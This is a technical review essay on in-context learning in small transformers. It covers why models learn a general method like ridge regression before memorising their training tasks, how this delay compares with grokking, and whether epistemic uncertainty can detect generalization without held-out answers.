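The one-weight case shows why a model reaches the general method on its way to the memorising one. If every example and query has x = 1, the memorising predictor for tasks −1 and +1 gives tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that is flat near −1 and +1. Ridge regression gives 0.8y, which is also the straight line that best fits this curve on the training data. So a model that has learned only the straight-line part of the memorising solution is already doing ridge regression, even though it trained on just two tasks.

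Adding the best cubic term changes the line to about 1.23y − 0.20y³. The table shows the answer at each stage for y = 0.5, along with the average squared error on the two training tasks and on new tasks drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1.

| What the learner has picked up | Answer for y = 0.5 | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best straight line | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
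| Best cubic curve | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Full memorising predictor | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The training error falls at every step, while the error on new tasks falls and then rises. (The cubic has a higher error on new tasks than the full memorising predictor because cubic curves are very inaccurate for large values of y.) The learner can therefore pass through the general method on its way to memorising, even though the training objective favours memorising throughout.

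Turnbull and Simon calculated the same rise and fall for a kernel machine with 16 training tasks. Their experiments matched the calculation up to about 50,000 training sequences, which was too few to reach the third stage. A network with fixed random features, trained on eight tasks, did reach it. Its error on new tasks dropped between about 100,000 and a million sequences and rose again after about ten million.

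In Turnbull and Simon's account, a partly trained model has learned broad statistics of the whole set of tasks, but not yet the details that distinguish one task from another. This "unfinished memorising" is different from a blurry memory of each task. Raventós and colleagues compared their transformer with a version of the memorising predictor that blurred its memory by replacing each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks. At moderate values of T, the transformer did better on new tasks than this predictor, even with the best possible amount of blurring.

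### Shape or number of tasks?

The straight line in the worked case depends only on the mean and variance of the training tasks. The tasks −1 and +1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as does the Gaussian distribution of new tasks, so the same line is right for the training tasks and the new ones. The cubic term also depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. If the training tasks were −1.73, 0 and +1.73, with 0 four times as common as each of the others, their kurtosis would match a Gaussian's and the best cubic term would be zero.

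This suggests a different reason why having many tasks helps. A small random sample from a Gaussian distribution can look unlike a Gaussian, and a model can use these chance irregularities to memorise the tasks. The irregularities shrink as the number of tasks T grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which can learn new features. Each model trained on one of three sets of 256 tasks, with eight weights per task. Every set had a mean of zero and the same variance in all directions. The first set was otherwise an ordinary random sample, while the researchers adjusted the second to have about 30% of a random sample's kurtosis and the third to have almost none. All the models first approached ridge regression. Those trained on the first set then began to memorise, those trained on the second kept using the general method for longer,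 and those trained on the third were still using it when training ended after 300,000 steps.

The comparison between the two adjusted sets is more informative than comparisons with the ordinary set, which also had some random skew (it was lopsided). The adjusted sets had no skew because each consisted of 128 tasks and their negatives. Removing the skew could therefore explain part of the delay between the ordinary set and the others. The models with almost no kurtosis might also have memorised later, as the theory predicts they eventually would.

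From these results, Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks follow a Gaussian distribution rather than on their number. The experiment does show that training on 256 tasks can lead to quite different outcomes depending on how the tasks are distributed. In an extreme case, a network with fixed random features learned to solve new three-weight tasks almost perfectly from only four carefully placed training tasks, and hadn't memorised them after about 800 million sequences.

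The number of tasks still matters indirectly. A small set can resemble a Gaussian only in a limited number of respects, and someone who draws tasks at random can make the set more Gaussian only by drawing more of them. The transformer experiment used 256 tasks throughout, so it can't rule out a direct effect as well. The researchers did vary the number from 1 to 1,024 for a network with fixed features, but they stopped most of those runs soon after the second stage. Those runs show how good the general solution gets with more tasks but not how long it lasts.

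### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen reach a similar order by counting how many numbers a model has to learn. In their problem, each document consists of words drawn at random from one hidden topic, and each of the T topics has its own probability for each of V words. The general solution predicts the next word from the words so far:

probability of a word = (its count so far + 1) / (number of words so far + V)

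This works for any topic. The specialised solution identifies which training topic the document came from and uses the stored probabilities for that topic.

After M words of training data, a learner that has to estimate P numbers pays an extra loss of about P/(2M). The specialised solution requires about T × V numbers. The general one is a simple map from counts to probabilities with V² numbers, however many topics there are. It becomes worthwhile once its extra loss, V²/(2M), is smaller than G, the amount by which it improves on guessing all words equally. The general solution therefore comes first if

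T is much larger than V/(2G)

For 32 words and documents of 128 words, G is roughly 0.23, so the number of topics has to be well above 70. With 512 topics, the general solution should become worthwhile after about 2,200 words of training data, and specialising should begin at around 16,000. A one-layer transformer trained with these settings follows this pattern: its loss first falls on both seen and new topics, then keeps falling on seen topics while rising on new ones.

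"First" here means with less data, not earlier in a single run. Cagnetta and Christensen trained separate models on collections of different sizes and left the dynamics of training for later work. The two orderings are probably closely related if a model sees fresh documents at every step, but they can differ if it repeats the same documents many times.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, do follow single runs exactly. They studied linear attention, a simplified attention layer whose weights change during training according to

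weights at time t = final weights + e^(−At) × (starting weights − final weights)

The matrix A depends on the training data and determines how fast each combination of weights settles. With inputs of ten numbers and ten training sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 sequences, the loss on new tasks fell steadily, so neither run generalised first and memorised later.

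This doesn't contradict the other results. As Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention models can't lose a general solution in favour of stored tasks, because they can't represent the memorising predictor. The network that failed with ten sequences had 110 adjustable weights and overfitted those sequences rather than switching to stored tasks.

### Simplicity against fit

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the whole course of training as a trade-off. They treat a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors. After N training steps, the weights depend on

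log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data for each predictor and comparing the file sizes. They fit the formula to trained models to get α, γ and a third number that sets how heavily complexity counts.

Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the simpler, general predictor gets most of the weight. The first term grows as training continues, until the better fit of the memorising predictor outweighs its complexity. The switch happens at

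N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α = 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would make the general solution last four times as long. Adding tasks lengthens the stored list, which raises ΔK, and brings the two predictors closer together, which lowers ΔL. Both changes postpone memorising, so the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

With three fitted numbers per setting, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression, including runs the researchers hadn't used for fitting. It also did well on a classification problem and on one that is essentially the topic problem above.

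This explanation implies that a model will eventually memorise its training tasks, however many there are, as long as doing so still lowers the loss. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that models trained on more than a threshold number of tasks keep getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because they saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. But they plot that drift for the topic problem, not for regression, so the two results don't conflict directly.

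This account assumes a preference for simple solutions instead of deriving one. It also assumes that a predictor with short code is easy for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues themselves consider a crucial limitation. Modular arithmetic illustrates the problem, because the complexity penalty on memorising may be too small there to put the general solution first. A list of 256 pairs of numbers below 29 takes only about 310 bytes, and a short program for solving two equations modulo 29 might not be much smaller. By contrast, a list of 256 regression tasks would take about 2,000 bytes even at one byte per weight.

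### What decides the order

One hypothesis is that models learn the general solution first when a crude version of it already helps. In regression, multiplying each example's answer by its input gives a little information about the task, and adding up these products gives more. An estimate that is 20% too low produces answers that are 20% too low, so every small improvement in the estimate lowers the loss.

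Partly correct solutions reduce the loss much less in modular arithmetic. If the right answer is 13, predicting 12 is penalised as much as predicting 3. A single example from an unknown task also doesn't narrow down the answer to most queries, because the 29 tasks that agree with it give 29 different answers to any query that isn't a multiple of the example. On such queries, a model without stored tasks can't do better than guessing until it combines at least two examples correctly.

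Stored tasks start to help sooner. With 256 training tasks, only nine or ten on average agree with the first example, so the lowest possible loss on these queries falls from 3.37 to about 2.2. This could explain why models trained on modular arithmetic do well on seen tasks first, though this loss may not be easy to reach.

Rescaling a single example solves some modular arithmetic queries, so the task does have a somewhat useful approximation, but a model has to learn it a little at a time. With 31 examples, a model that could only double an example would answer about 4% of queries on a new task. To reach 65%, it would have to learn to multiply by every number from 1 to 28.

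In the image problem of Singh and colleagues, even a crude version of the general solution is very useful, though the solution isn't smooth in any obvious sense. Copying one of the eight labels at random is right at least three times out of eight, while guessing among all 1,600 labels is almost always wrong. So the hypothesis is probably better stated in terms of early partial success than smoothness.

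The closest thing to a test is a pair of experiments that removed a weak clue. When Nguyen and Reddy balanced the labels in each input, many more of their models failed to learn to look labels up, even though the method and the number of items to memorise stayed the same. Gibson and colleagues used sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the one before the current symbol. This encourages the model to attend to the previous position. When they removed the clue by replacing the second-to-last symbol with a random draw, attention to the previous position in their simplified transformer grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it, so it started more slowly. They used an unlimited supply of chains, so there was nothing to memorise and the experiment couldn't show whether the order of learning would change.

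The Markov chain experiments also show that early partial success can't be the whole explanation. Gibson and colleagues' models learned to count pairs of symbols only after a long plateau, but with enough chains they still did so before memorising them. A general solution that brings little early improvement can therefore be learned first if memorising is slow enough.

Memorising may be unusually fast in modular arithmetic. Two examples are normally enough to determine a task exactly, whereas a model needs many words to estimate a topic's dozens of probabilities. The modular experiments also repeat the same combinations of task and input tens of thousands of times, so a model can store individual answers. In the regression experiments, the inputs are new random numbers each time, so a model can store only the tasks. Any of these differences could reverse the order even if the general rule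 is no harder to approximate. Six-layer models trained on 256 modular tasks later lose the general solution, so both orders can occur in a single run.

Separating these explanations would require changing the difficulty of the general rule while keeping the number of tasks and the difficulty of storing them fixed. The kurtosis experiment did the reverse, making the tasks harder to memorise while ridge regression remained the general solution. One option would be to use 256 fixed pairs (a, b), place the answer ax + by on a circle, and score predictions by their distance from the right point. On a very large circle the answers never wrap around, so the problem is ordinary regression. On a small circle they wrap around many times, so a slight error in a or b ruins the answer. The stored tasks would be the same in both cases. If models generalise first on large circles and memorise first on small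 ones, that would support the view that early partial success matters. If the order is the same on both, the difficulty of storing tasks or the repetition of inputs would be a better explanation.

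## Is this delay the same phenomenon as grokking?

The delay in modular in-context learning broadly resembles grokking, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. The comparison is harder because researchers use "grokking" both for a shape of training curve and for an explanation of it. The table compares the two on six criteria, using the modular experiments of He and colleagues and Qchohi and Rossi.

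| Criterion | Grokking on one table | Held-out modular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits its training data first | Yes, almost perfectly | Roughly in deeper models, no in two-layer models |
| A plateau follows | Yes, often a long one | Probably, but of unknown length |
| The rise is abrupt | Sometimes | Unclear |
| The delay needs weight decay | No, though decay usually helps | Unknown |
| Internal progress comes before the rise | Yes, in the cases studied | Untested |
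| What the test holds out | Cells of a familiar table | Whole tables |

### Fitting the training data

In ordinary grokking, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% and stays there while the network's method changes. He and colleagues' two-layer models solve held-out tasks without having fitted their training data, so by the usual definition they don't grok. The deeper models stay much more accurate on their training tasks and come closer to the usual pattern.

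This also affects which explanations could work. On a single table, a list of stored answers and a general rule can both fit the training cells perfectly. Their training loss is then the same, so something else, such as weight decay, can determine which one the model learns. In the in-context problem, storing the tasks gives a slightly lower loss when examples are scarce. With 256 training tasks, an ideal model that stores them would have a loss about 0.04 lower per answer than an ideal model that doesn't, averaged over the 32 answers in a sequence. Switching to the general method therefore slightly raises a model's training loss, which may be why some six-layer models switch back.

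### Plateaus and jumps

A plateau on held-out tasks is good evidence of grokking only if the model has finished learning the training tasks. In the four-layer run where the model learned six tasks almost at once, the other 250 training tasks also plateaued for a while. If held-out tasks improve together with those 250, the model was just slow to learn most of its training data. To rule this out, one could measure the delay from when the slowest training tasks reach the threshold, instead of from when the average does.

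How abruptly accuracy rises is weak evidence for or against this delay being grokking. The best-known grokking run took roughly 900,000 steps to go from its first visible improvement to near-perfect accuracy, and it looks like a jump mainly because the chart has a logarithmic time axis. The modular arithmetic curves of He and colleagues average three runs, so three sudden jumps at different times could look like one gradual rise. A fairer comparison would divide the time each run takes to go from 10% to 90% accuracy by the length of the plateau before it.

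### New combinations and new parts

Whether a training run counts as grokking can depend entirely on which examples are held out for testing. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on 40,000 artificial facts, analogous to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training data also included some facts that combine two others, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model had to recall the individual facts from its weights, so this is not in-context learning.

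The model trained on all the single facts and on some of the two-step facts that follow from 95% of them. The easier of two tests used the rest of those two-step facts. The harder test required combining the other 5% of single facts, which the model had seen only on their own.

Training accuracy passed 99% at about 14,000 steps. Accuracy on the easier test had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. There was no sign of success on the harder test even after two million steps. Whether this kind of model groks therefore depends on which test is used.

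Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the model stores its facts. The model looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so the upper layers must hold a copy of the second fact. Training encourages such a copy only for facts used as the second step in some training example.

Held-out modular tasks resemble the harder test because no training sequence comes from them. They also resemble the easier test, because with 256 training tasks, nearly every value of a and b occurs in some training task, so a held-out pair is usually a new combination of familiar coefficients. Solving it is still a bigger step than filling in a blank cell of a familiar table, but the task may be more familiar to the model than the term "held-out task" suggests.

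The experiment also suggests why variety in training might shorten a delay. The main run had 7.2 two-step facts for every single fact used in combinations. A model that memorised everything would store about 314,000 facts, while one that looked up two single facts in turn would need at most two copies of each, or 80,000. Adding two-step facts therefore increases the storage needed for memorising far more than for looking facts up. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio to 18, the model reached 96.7% on the easier test before its training accuracy had levelled off. Adding entities and facts at a fixed ratio left the gap between the training and test curves about the same, measured in passes through the data.

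Adding modular tasks likewise gives a memorising model more to store, but not much more if it stores rules instead of answers.

### Progress inside the network

Wang and colleagues found that the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) had a growing influence on the final answer during the long plateau. They measured this by replacing the part of the network's state that held the entity and checking whether the answer changed. Song and Ye note that, in ordinary modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had already traced how the general circuit formed before test accuracy improved. In both cases, the mechanism for generalizing formed slowly while accuracy stayed flat.

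No comparable record exists for the modular in-context models, because He and colleagues examined the models' circles of numbers only after training. If the circles appear well before accuracy rises on held-out tasks, that would be a real similarity to grokking. If they appear while the model is still learning its training tasks, they may be part of the arithmetic that both the stored rules and the general method need.

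A training curve can also look like grokking without the expected mechanism behind it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the modular arithmetic study, used the same kind of two-step facts but trained transformers that reuse one set of weights across layers. These models can use the same stored facts for both steps, and they did learn to pass the harder test. Training accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, the correct intermediate entity began to appear consistently in the middle layers, and the final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

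The researchers then added training examples in which the rarely used facts served as the second step, but not the first. The accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but this time the model's correct answers didn't depend on first recovering the right intermediate entity. After training on 2,000 new facts, the model had memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones. Models that did recover the intermediate entity could combine a new fact with an old one if the new fact came first.

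The experiments covered only a few ways of adding data, and the method for reading the middle layers could miss an entity that the network represents in an unusual form. But the poor transfer is separate evidence that the two kinds of model work differently. With extra examples for both steps, the model formed the expected circuit within 300,000 training steps, so the mechanism can also appear without the long delay.

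The curve could also be misleading in modular arithmetic. If a model learned late to rescale single examples but never learned to combine them, its curve would look like grokking that stopped partway. Scoring queries that are multiples of an earlier example separately from the rest would reveal this.

### A slow fall in the size of the weights

Three recent accounts of ordinary grokking could be extended to in-context learning, but nobody has tested any of them in that setting. Qchohi and Rossi analyse a linear model with delayed generalization, but it has no in-context examples.

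The first account is a formula for the length of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the idea that a memorising solution needs larger weights than a general one. Once the network has fitted its training data, weight decay gradually shrinks the weights until the network reaches the general solution. If V is the sum of the squares of all the weights, the delay is roughly

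delay ≈ (1/γ) × log(V when memorising / V when generalising)

where γ is the fraction by which V shrinks per step.

The main runs, on addition modulo 97, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight-decay setting of 1. Decay alone shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, and V by about 0.2%. V fell from about 3,900 to 300, a factor of 13, so the formula predicts a delay of ln(13) / 0.002, or about 1,280 steps, compared with a measured average of 1,000.

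Truong and colleagues found that V shrank by 0.14% per step and concluded that the AdamW optimiser speeds up the decay. But they compared this with the 0.1% rate for single weights, when V should be compared with the 0.2% rate for squares. V therefore shrank more slowly than it would have from decay alone, presumably because the gradients kept pushing some weights back up.

The formula correctly predicts the broad effect of weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100. At 2, only three of the ten runs generalised, and at 5 none did. No run at 0.01 or below generalised either, but this doesn't show that weak decay prevents grokking, because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps and the formula predicts a delay of around 100,000 at 0.01.

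The formula explains the delay for multiplication less well. Modulo 97, the delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger drop in V, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about 20% larger, so something else must make multiplication slow to generalise. This matters here because the in-context tasks also involve multiplication.

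They also tested a problem where the account predicts no delay. The network was given a string of 20 to 40 binary digits and had to determine whether an odd number of three particular digits were 1, without being told which three. In all 15 runs, it did well on new strings as soon as it fitted the training data, or slightly earlier. V was 1.6 to 2 times larger at the end than when the network first fitted the data, so there was no high peak for V to fall from. This fits the account, although the network was not a transformer and had plenty of training data, which could itself have prevented the delay.

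For the account to hold in the modular in-context models, V must be high while they rely on stored tasks and must fall before they solve held-out ones. At the peak learning rate used by He and colleagues, weight decay shrinks V by about 0.06% per step. If V also had to fall by a factor of 13, the delay would be about 4,300 steps. Qchohi and Rossi halved the weight-decay setting, so their delay should be about twice as long. Recording V during training would be an easy first check, but neither team reports doing so.

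There are two reasons to doubt that the formula would carry over unchanged. First, it assumes that both solutions fit the training data equally well, but here memorising the tasks fits the data slightly better. Second, some six-layer models go back to memorising with weight decay set to 2. If the general solution does have smaller weights, the lower loss from memorising must eventually outweigh that advantage in these models.

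It's also unclear whether the in-context ability needs weight decay at all. He et al. tried weight decay from 0.5 to 5 on two-layer models but report no run without it. Qchohi and Rossi trained models using IVON with weight decay of only 0.000001 or 0.00001 (the paper gives both), and these models still did well on held-out tasks with seen inputs. However, IVON also adds noise to the weights during training and rescales its updates, so the models may still have been regularised despite the tiny weight decay. The published scores are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the ability appeared late.

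### Which solution is faster to learn

Song and Ye explain why small networks can generalise on modular division without a delay while larger ones memorise first. For each network size, they measured the time to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division problems and the time to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information as the training set. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more steeply with size, so beyond a certain size memorising is faster than generalising.

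This crossing point is a fairly good predictor of the network size at which grokking begins. Across ten moduli, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would show a delay in every run. This held for all sizes tested at moduli 193, 197 and 199, but there were five exceptions at moduli between 173 and 191.

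The method could easily be applied to in-context learning, using tables of random numbers to measure how quickly a model memorises and held-out real tables to measure how quickly it generalises. The account would predict no delay for models that memorise slowly.

As a rough guide, Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, the answers for 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs would take up about 13% of the two-layer model's capacity and 4% of the six-layer model's. By their formula, the two-layer model would then need about three or four times as many passes through the data as the six-layer one to memorise these answers.

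Slower memorising might partly explain why the two-layer models never reach the stage where they handle new inputs but not new tasks. But depth also limits which methods a model can learn. Song and Ye varied mainly width, and their tests of depth were inconclusive.

The in-context experiments on recalled labels and Markov chains support the idea of a race between two solutions, but the general solution in these experiments usually forms early or not at all. A race can explain which solution forms first, but does not by itself explain why a model keeps changing after it has memorised its training data.

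### A delay without weight decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* gives one possible reason, that memorising leaves some error behind. In its simple model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful feature equal to εy, and d features of pure noise. The useful feature determines the label exactly, but ε is small, so the network learns to use this feature slowly. The noise features match many of the training labels by chance, and the network quickly learns to use them.

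Let θ be the contribution of the useful feature, from 0 to 1. After the fast early phase, it changes at the rate

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

where λ is the weight decay and q is the part of the error that the noise features can't remove. With n training examples, q is about 1 − d/n. As θ grows, the network relies less on noise and its test accuracy rises. Without weight decay, this takes a time proportional to 1/(εq), apart from the effect of the starting value, so a weak signal is enough to produce a long delay.

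With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, q is about 0.1. *Statistical Vignettes* reports that the network reaches 95% test accuracy with no weight decay but fails when λ is 0.001. According to the equation, it fails because θ settles at 1 − λ/(εq), which is zero in that case. Weight decay, the driving force in Truong and colleagues' account, can here remove the general solution.

If there are more noise features than examples, q is zero. The network can then fit every training label using noise, and nothing pushes it to learn the useful feature. For this account to apply to in-context learning, memorising must therefore leave errors that the general method can correct. A model that has stored all 256 tasks perfectly still makes errors at the start of each sequence, where it has too few examples to tell the tasks apart, but the general method does no better there. The correctable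 errors would have to come later in the sequence. Such errors may well exist, because the models that solve held-out tasks are not perfectly accurate on their training tasks. Plotting the training loss by position just before the rise would show whether these errors are present.

### Could one run contain two delays?

The modular testbed holds out both inputs and tasks, so a model might grok twice. It would first memorise individual answers. After a delay, it would learn the rules of its training tasks, which would let it handle new inputs. After a second delay, it would learn to infer rules it had never seen.

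Weight decay explains the first change, from storing answers to storing rules, much better than the second, from rules to a general method. The first change saves a great deal of memory, but the second saves at most two numbers per task, plus whatever the network uses to choose among the rules, and it slightly raises the training loss. The first delay could therefore be grokking in the usual sense, while the second could depend on something else, such as how quickly the model learns to combine examples.

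However, the outcomes that He and colleagues mapped don't suggest a fixed order. Depending on how many tasks and inputs they are trained on, six-layer models can end up handling new inputs but not new tasks, or the reverse. These outcomes come from separate models, though, so a single run could still go through both changes in sequence.

To find out, one would follow individual runs and record when each kind of accuracy crosses the same threshold. In every test, the examples in the prompt should be familiar (x, y) pairs, so that any new x appears only in the query.

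| What a single run shows | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Success on new inputs, a plateau, then success on new tasks | Two delays |
| Success on both at about the same time | One change, to a method that covers both |
| Success on new tasks first | The model infers tasks but still depends on familiar inputs |

Qchohi and Rossi already score all three combinations of held-out inputs and tasks, so this would require little more than changing the examples and recording each run's crossing times.

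The case for two separate delays, one on new inputs and one on new tasks, would be more convincing if experiments could change each delay separately. Two plateaus on a chart wouldn't be enough, because one slow process could pass two thresholds at different times. Training on more of the inputs should shorten the delay on new inputs, and training on more tasks should shorten the delay on new tasks. If stronger weight decay shortened only the delay on new inputs, the delay on new tasks would probably not be grokking of the kind that Truong and colleagues describe.

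## Can the change be detected without answers from held-out tasks?

In small experiments, the change can be partly detected without answers from held-out tasks. Qchohi and Rossi estimated how much a model's predictions would vary if its weights took other values that fit the training data about equally well. This estimate doesn't use the right answer to the query. By the end of training, the estimated variation was small in models that could infer new tasks and large in models that couldn't. But most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it is unclear whether the method would be useful as a warning during training.

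### Disagreement between weight settings

Training ends with one set of weights, although many similar sets would fit the data almost as well. Bayesian methods describe all of them at once with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior. Qchohi and Rossi draw several weight settings from an approximate posterior and run each one on the same input. Each setting gives a probability for every one of the 29 answers. They then compute

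epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all 29 answers are equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and is meant to capture the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the right weights.

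Suppose there are two weight settings, A and B, and both divide their probability between the answers 13 and 4.

| | A: 13 / 4 | B: 13 / 4 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both favour 13 | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| They disagree | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Undecided settings and disagreeing settings have the same average prediction here, 50% for each answer, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

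Epistemic uncertainty is calculated without the right answer. If the right answer is 4, two weight settings that both favour 13 are wrong, yet their epistemic uncertainty is zero. An untrained network can also score close to zero, because every weight setting gives similar probabilities to all the answers. We therefore expect epistemic uncertainty to start low, rise when the model becomes confident in answers that depend on its exact weights, and fall when most settings give the same answer.

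### Two approximations

The exact posterior is far too hard to compute for a network of this size. One of the two approximations comes from IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the optimiser that keeps a mean and a spread for each weight. At every training step, it draws one random setting from them and computes the gradient there. Weights whose exact value matters a lot for the loss get a small spread:

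spread = 1 / √(N(h + δ))

Here h estimates how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes, δ is a small constant that acts as weight decay, and N is the number of task-input combinations in the training data.

The other approximation, last-layer Laplace, treats the loss around an AdamW model's final weights as quadratic and samples new weights from a Gaussian that is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply. It does this only for the last layer, which turns a vector of 512 numbers into scores for the 29 answers. That layer has 29 × 512 = 14,848 weights, less than 0.1% of the model's roughly 19 million.

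All the Laplace samples therefore share the same attention heads and use the examples in the same way. They can differ in which answer they assign to the final vector, but they can't represent uncertainty about whether the model should match the examples to a stored task or work out the task from them.

Work on ordinary grokking suggests this is a real limitation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a network's last layer separately from the layers that produce its internal representations. On modular addition and two other artificial problems, the representations improved gradually, well before accuracy on held-out data rose, while the last layer was already biased towards the training data. Last-layer Laplace can detect this improvement only through its effect on the final vector.

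### Tasks, examples and wrong labels

With few training tasks, most of the total uncertainty was epistemic on all three held-out test sets. A typical weight setting thus gave fairly confident predictions, but the predictions differed between settings. From 256 tasks upwards, epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply under both methods. Accuracy on held-out tasks with familiar inputs also became high at 256 tasks.

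Part of this drop may come from the method. Going from 32 to 512 tasks multiplies N in IVON's formula by sixteen. If the curvature stayed the same, every weight's spread would shrink to a quarter, and the settings would disagree less even if the model still used stored tasks. The Laplace approximation probably narrows too, because it sums curvature estimates over the training examples. This effect should produce a steady decline as tasks are added, so it doesn't easily explain a sharp drop at 256, but it complicates comparisons between models trained on very different numbers of tasks. Giving all the models the same spread would show how much this effect matters.

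Qchohi and Rossi also report that aleatoric uncertainty stayed high as the number of tasks grew, which is odd because the arithmetic contains no noise. A perfect solver would have almost no uncertainty about the final answer. Its uncertainty would average only about 0.2 over all 32 positions, with nearly all of it coming from the first two. A high value must mean that individual weight settings spread probability over several answers even when the examples determine the correct one.

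This matters most for held-out tasks with held-out inputs, where many IVON models trained on 256 tasks did badly. If their epistemic uncertainty was also low, anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that they had generalised, and total uncertainty would have been the better guide.

Qchohi and Rossi studied context length by giving between 1 and 32 examples to models trained on 256 tasks and 80% of the inputs. Accuracy rose with each added example, and aleatoric uncertainty fell and then leveled off. Epistemic uncertainty rose over the first few examples and then dropped steeply.

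They attribute the rise to the model's initial uncertainty about the task. But an unknown task doesn't by itself make predictions differ between weight settings. After one example, the best prediction for most queries gives each answer equal probability, and if every setting gives that prediction, epistemic uncertainty is zero. It probably rises once there are enough examples for some settings to give the right answer, and falls once nearly all of them do.

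Wrong labels in the context raised both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty increased in proportion to the noise level, and epistemic uncertainty increased more under Laplace than under IVON. The researchers had expected mainly epistemic uncertainty to increase, since wrong labels make the task harder to infer.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses "epistemic" differently, for uncertainty that comes from having too few examples in the context. Suppose the examples leave two tasks possible, and every weight setting gives them equal probability. This uncertainty is epistemic by that paper's definition, because more examples would remove it, but aleatoric under the formula above, because the weight settings agree.

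Most of the noisy contexts were still unambiguous. Even with half of the labels replaced at random, the true task fits far more of the 31 examples than any other task does, so an ideal solver that allowed for errors would be almost certain of the answer. The models had trained only on correct labels, so learning to allow for errors would not have lowered their training loss.

### A linear model with a delay

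The transformer is too complicated to analyse exactly, so Qchohi and Rossi turned to linear regression, where earlier work had found delayed generalization. Their model has d weights and is fitted to n data points. Each answer is a weighted sum of d random inputs, plus noise with variance σ². The model's prior, set before it sees any data, gives the weights a typical size of τ.

The training inputs vary more along some directions than along others. Let ν be their variance along one direction. The error in the weights along that direction then shrinks during training as

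e^(−at), where a = (n/σ²)ν + 1/τ²

Learning is therefore fast along directions in which the data vary a lot and slow along the rest. The squared error along each direction shrinks as e^(−2at), and both training error and test error are sums of these terms. The test error weights every direction equally because new inputs vary equally in all directions. The training error multiplies each term by ν, because a wrong weight affects predictions less when the inputs vary less along its direction.

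Two directions are enough to produce a delay. Suppose that ν is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along the other, n/σ² is 1, the prior term 1/τ² is negligible, and both squared errors start at 1. Leaving out constant factors, the errors are:

| Time | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| 221 | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

The training error falls to 0.012 by time 3, but the test error doesn't fall that far until time 221. The model learns along the slow direction throughout, rather than starting at time 221, but the training error hardly reflects this learning.

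With many weights, the delay depends on the ratio λ = d/n, the number of parameters per data point. (This λ has nothing to do with weight decay.) For large n and d with λ below 1, random matrix theory shows that ν ranges from (1 − √λ)² to (1 + √λ)². Late in training, the slowest directions dominate both errors, which then fall at the same exponential rate:

κ = 2 × [(n/σ²)(1 − √λ)² + 1/τ²]

At that stage the test error is larger than the training error by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². The delay is the time the test error needs to fall by this factor, which is the logarithm of the factor divided by κ:

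delay = log(1/(1 − √λ)) / ((n/σ²)(1 − √λ)² + 1/τ²)

With n/σ² = 1, the formula gives these delays:

| λ | Negligible prior term | 1/τ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1,130 | 235 |
| 0.99 | 211,000 | 530 |

The delay grows very quickly as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points, because some directions then have almost no data. The prior plays the same role as weight decay and shortens the longest delays most. The formula is an approximation for late times, which means well beyond time 200 at λ = 0.9 without the prior term.

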